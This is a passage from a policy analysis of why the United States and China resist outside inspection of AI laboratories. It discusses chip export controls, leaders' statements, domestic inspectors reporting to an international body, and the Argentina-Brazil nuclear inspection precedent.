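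The United States was meanwhile tightening its chip controls. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis, notes that a rule further limiting China's access to chips took effect on the day the two leaders met. Export controls are in a sense the US substitute for inspection. They aim to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power, so that nobody has to check what they do with it. They also give China less reason to open its data centers to inspectors from a country that is trying to deny it the chips inside them.

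### What the two governments say about outside inspection

Trump came close to ruling out inspection in September. He told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "I'm not looking to open it up." He was talking about sharing technology in general, not about inspectors, but inspection would be one way of opening up. The American government reasoned similarly when it gave up anytime-anywhere inspection in 1987.

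China has been friendlier to international institutions, at least in principle. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI and encourage cooperation, while the United States rejected regulation by international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The proposal, as reported, would require much less of China than letting the body's staff into its data centers, and China gives up little by supporting the organisation while Washington opposes it.

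Beijing has also responded coolly to Amodei's plan. His essay proposes slowing development while blocking chip sales to China and taking other steps to preserve the American lead. When Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it on 14 September, a spokesman said threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a reply to the essay's framing, not as a position on any particular mechanism. He thinks Beijing will judge a safety proposal partly by its effect on the competition, as any government in second place probably would.

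### Could domestic inspectors report abroad?

Countries could get around this deadlock by inspecting their own companies first. Evaluators and regulators would work out what records to ask for, train staff and learn which errors are innocent. An international body could later receive their reports and look into anything odd. Belfield's proposal for an AI agency follows roughly this path, and the IAEA similarly starts from each state's own accounts. Domestic inspection also avoids the secrecy problem for a while, because a company has less to fear from its own country's inspectors than from a rival power's.

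One objection is that the rival power would not believe the reports. Beijing would see METR as an American group chosen by an American company, with friends on the company's staff and a list of things it may not publish. American officials would trust a Chinese regulator even less, because it answers to the government whose compliance is in question. Either government could also order its inspectors to leave out military work, much as the nuclear-weapon states kept exclusions from IAEA inspection.

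The IAEA can answer such doubts by measuring nuclear material, but a foreign body checking past computation would have to rely on records. Evaluators such as METR could start keeping hashes of a laboratory's computing records now, so that a foreign inspector could check years later that the records had not been altered. The terms published so far do not appear to include such an arrangement.

Argentina and Brazil, which both had secretive nuclear programs, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects the sites. Each government could believe the joint agency's reports because its own people had helped write them. In theory, American and Chinese evaluators could share offices at Anthropic and at a Chinese laboratory. But Argentina and Brazil had first decided to end their nuclear rivalry,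 and neither the United States nor China has suggested ending their rivalry over AI.
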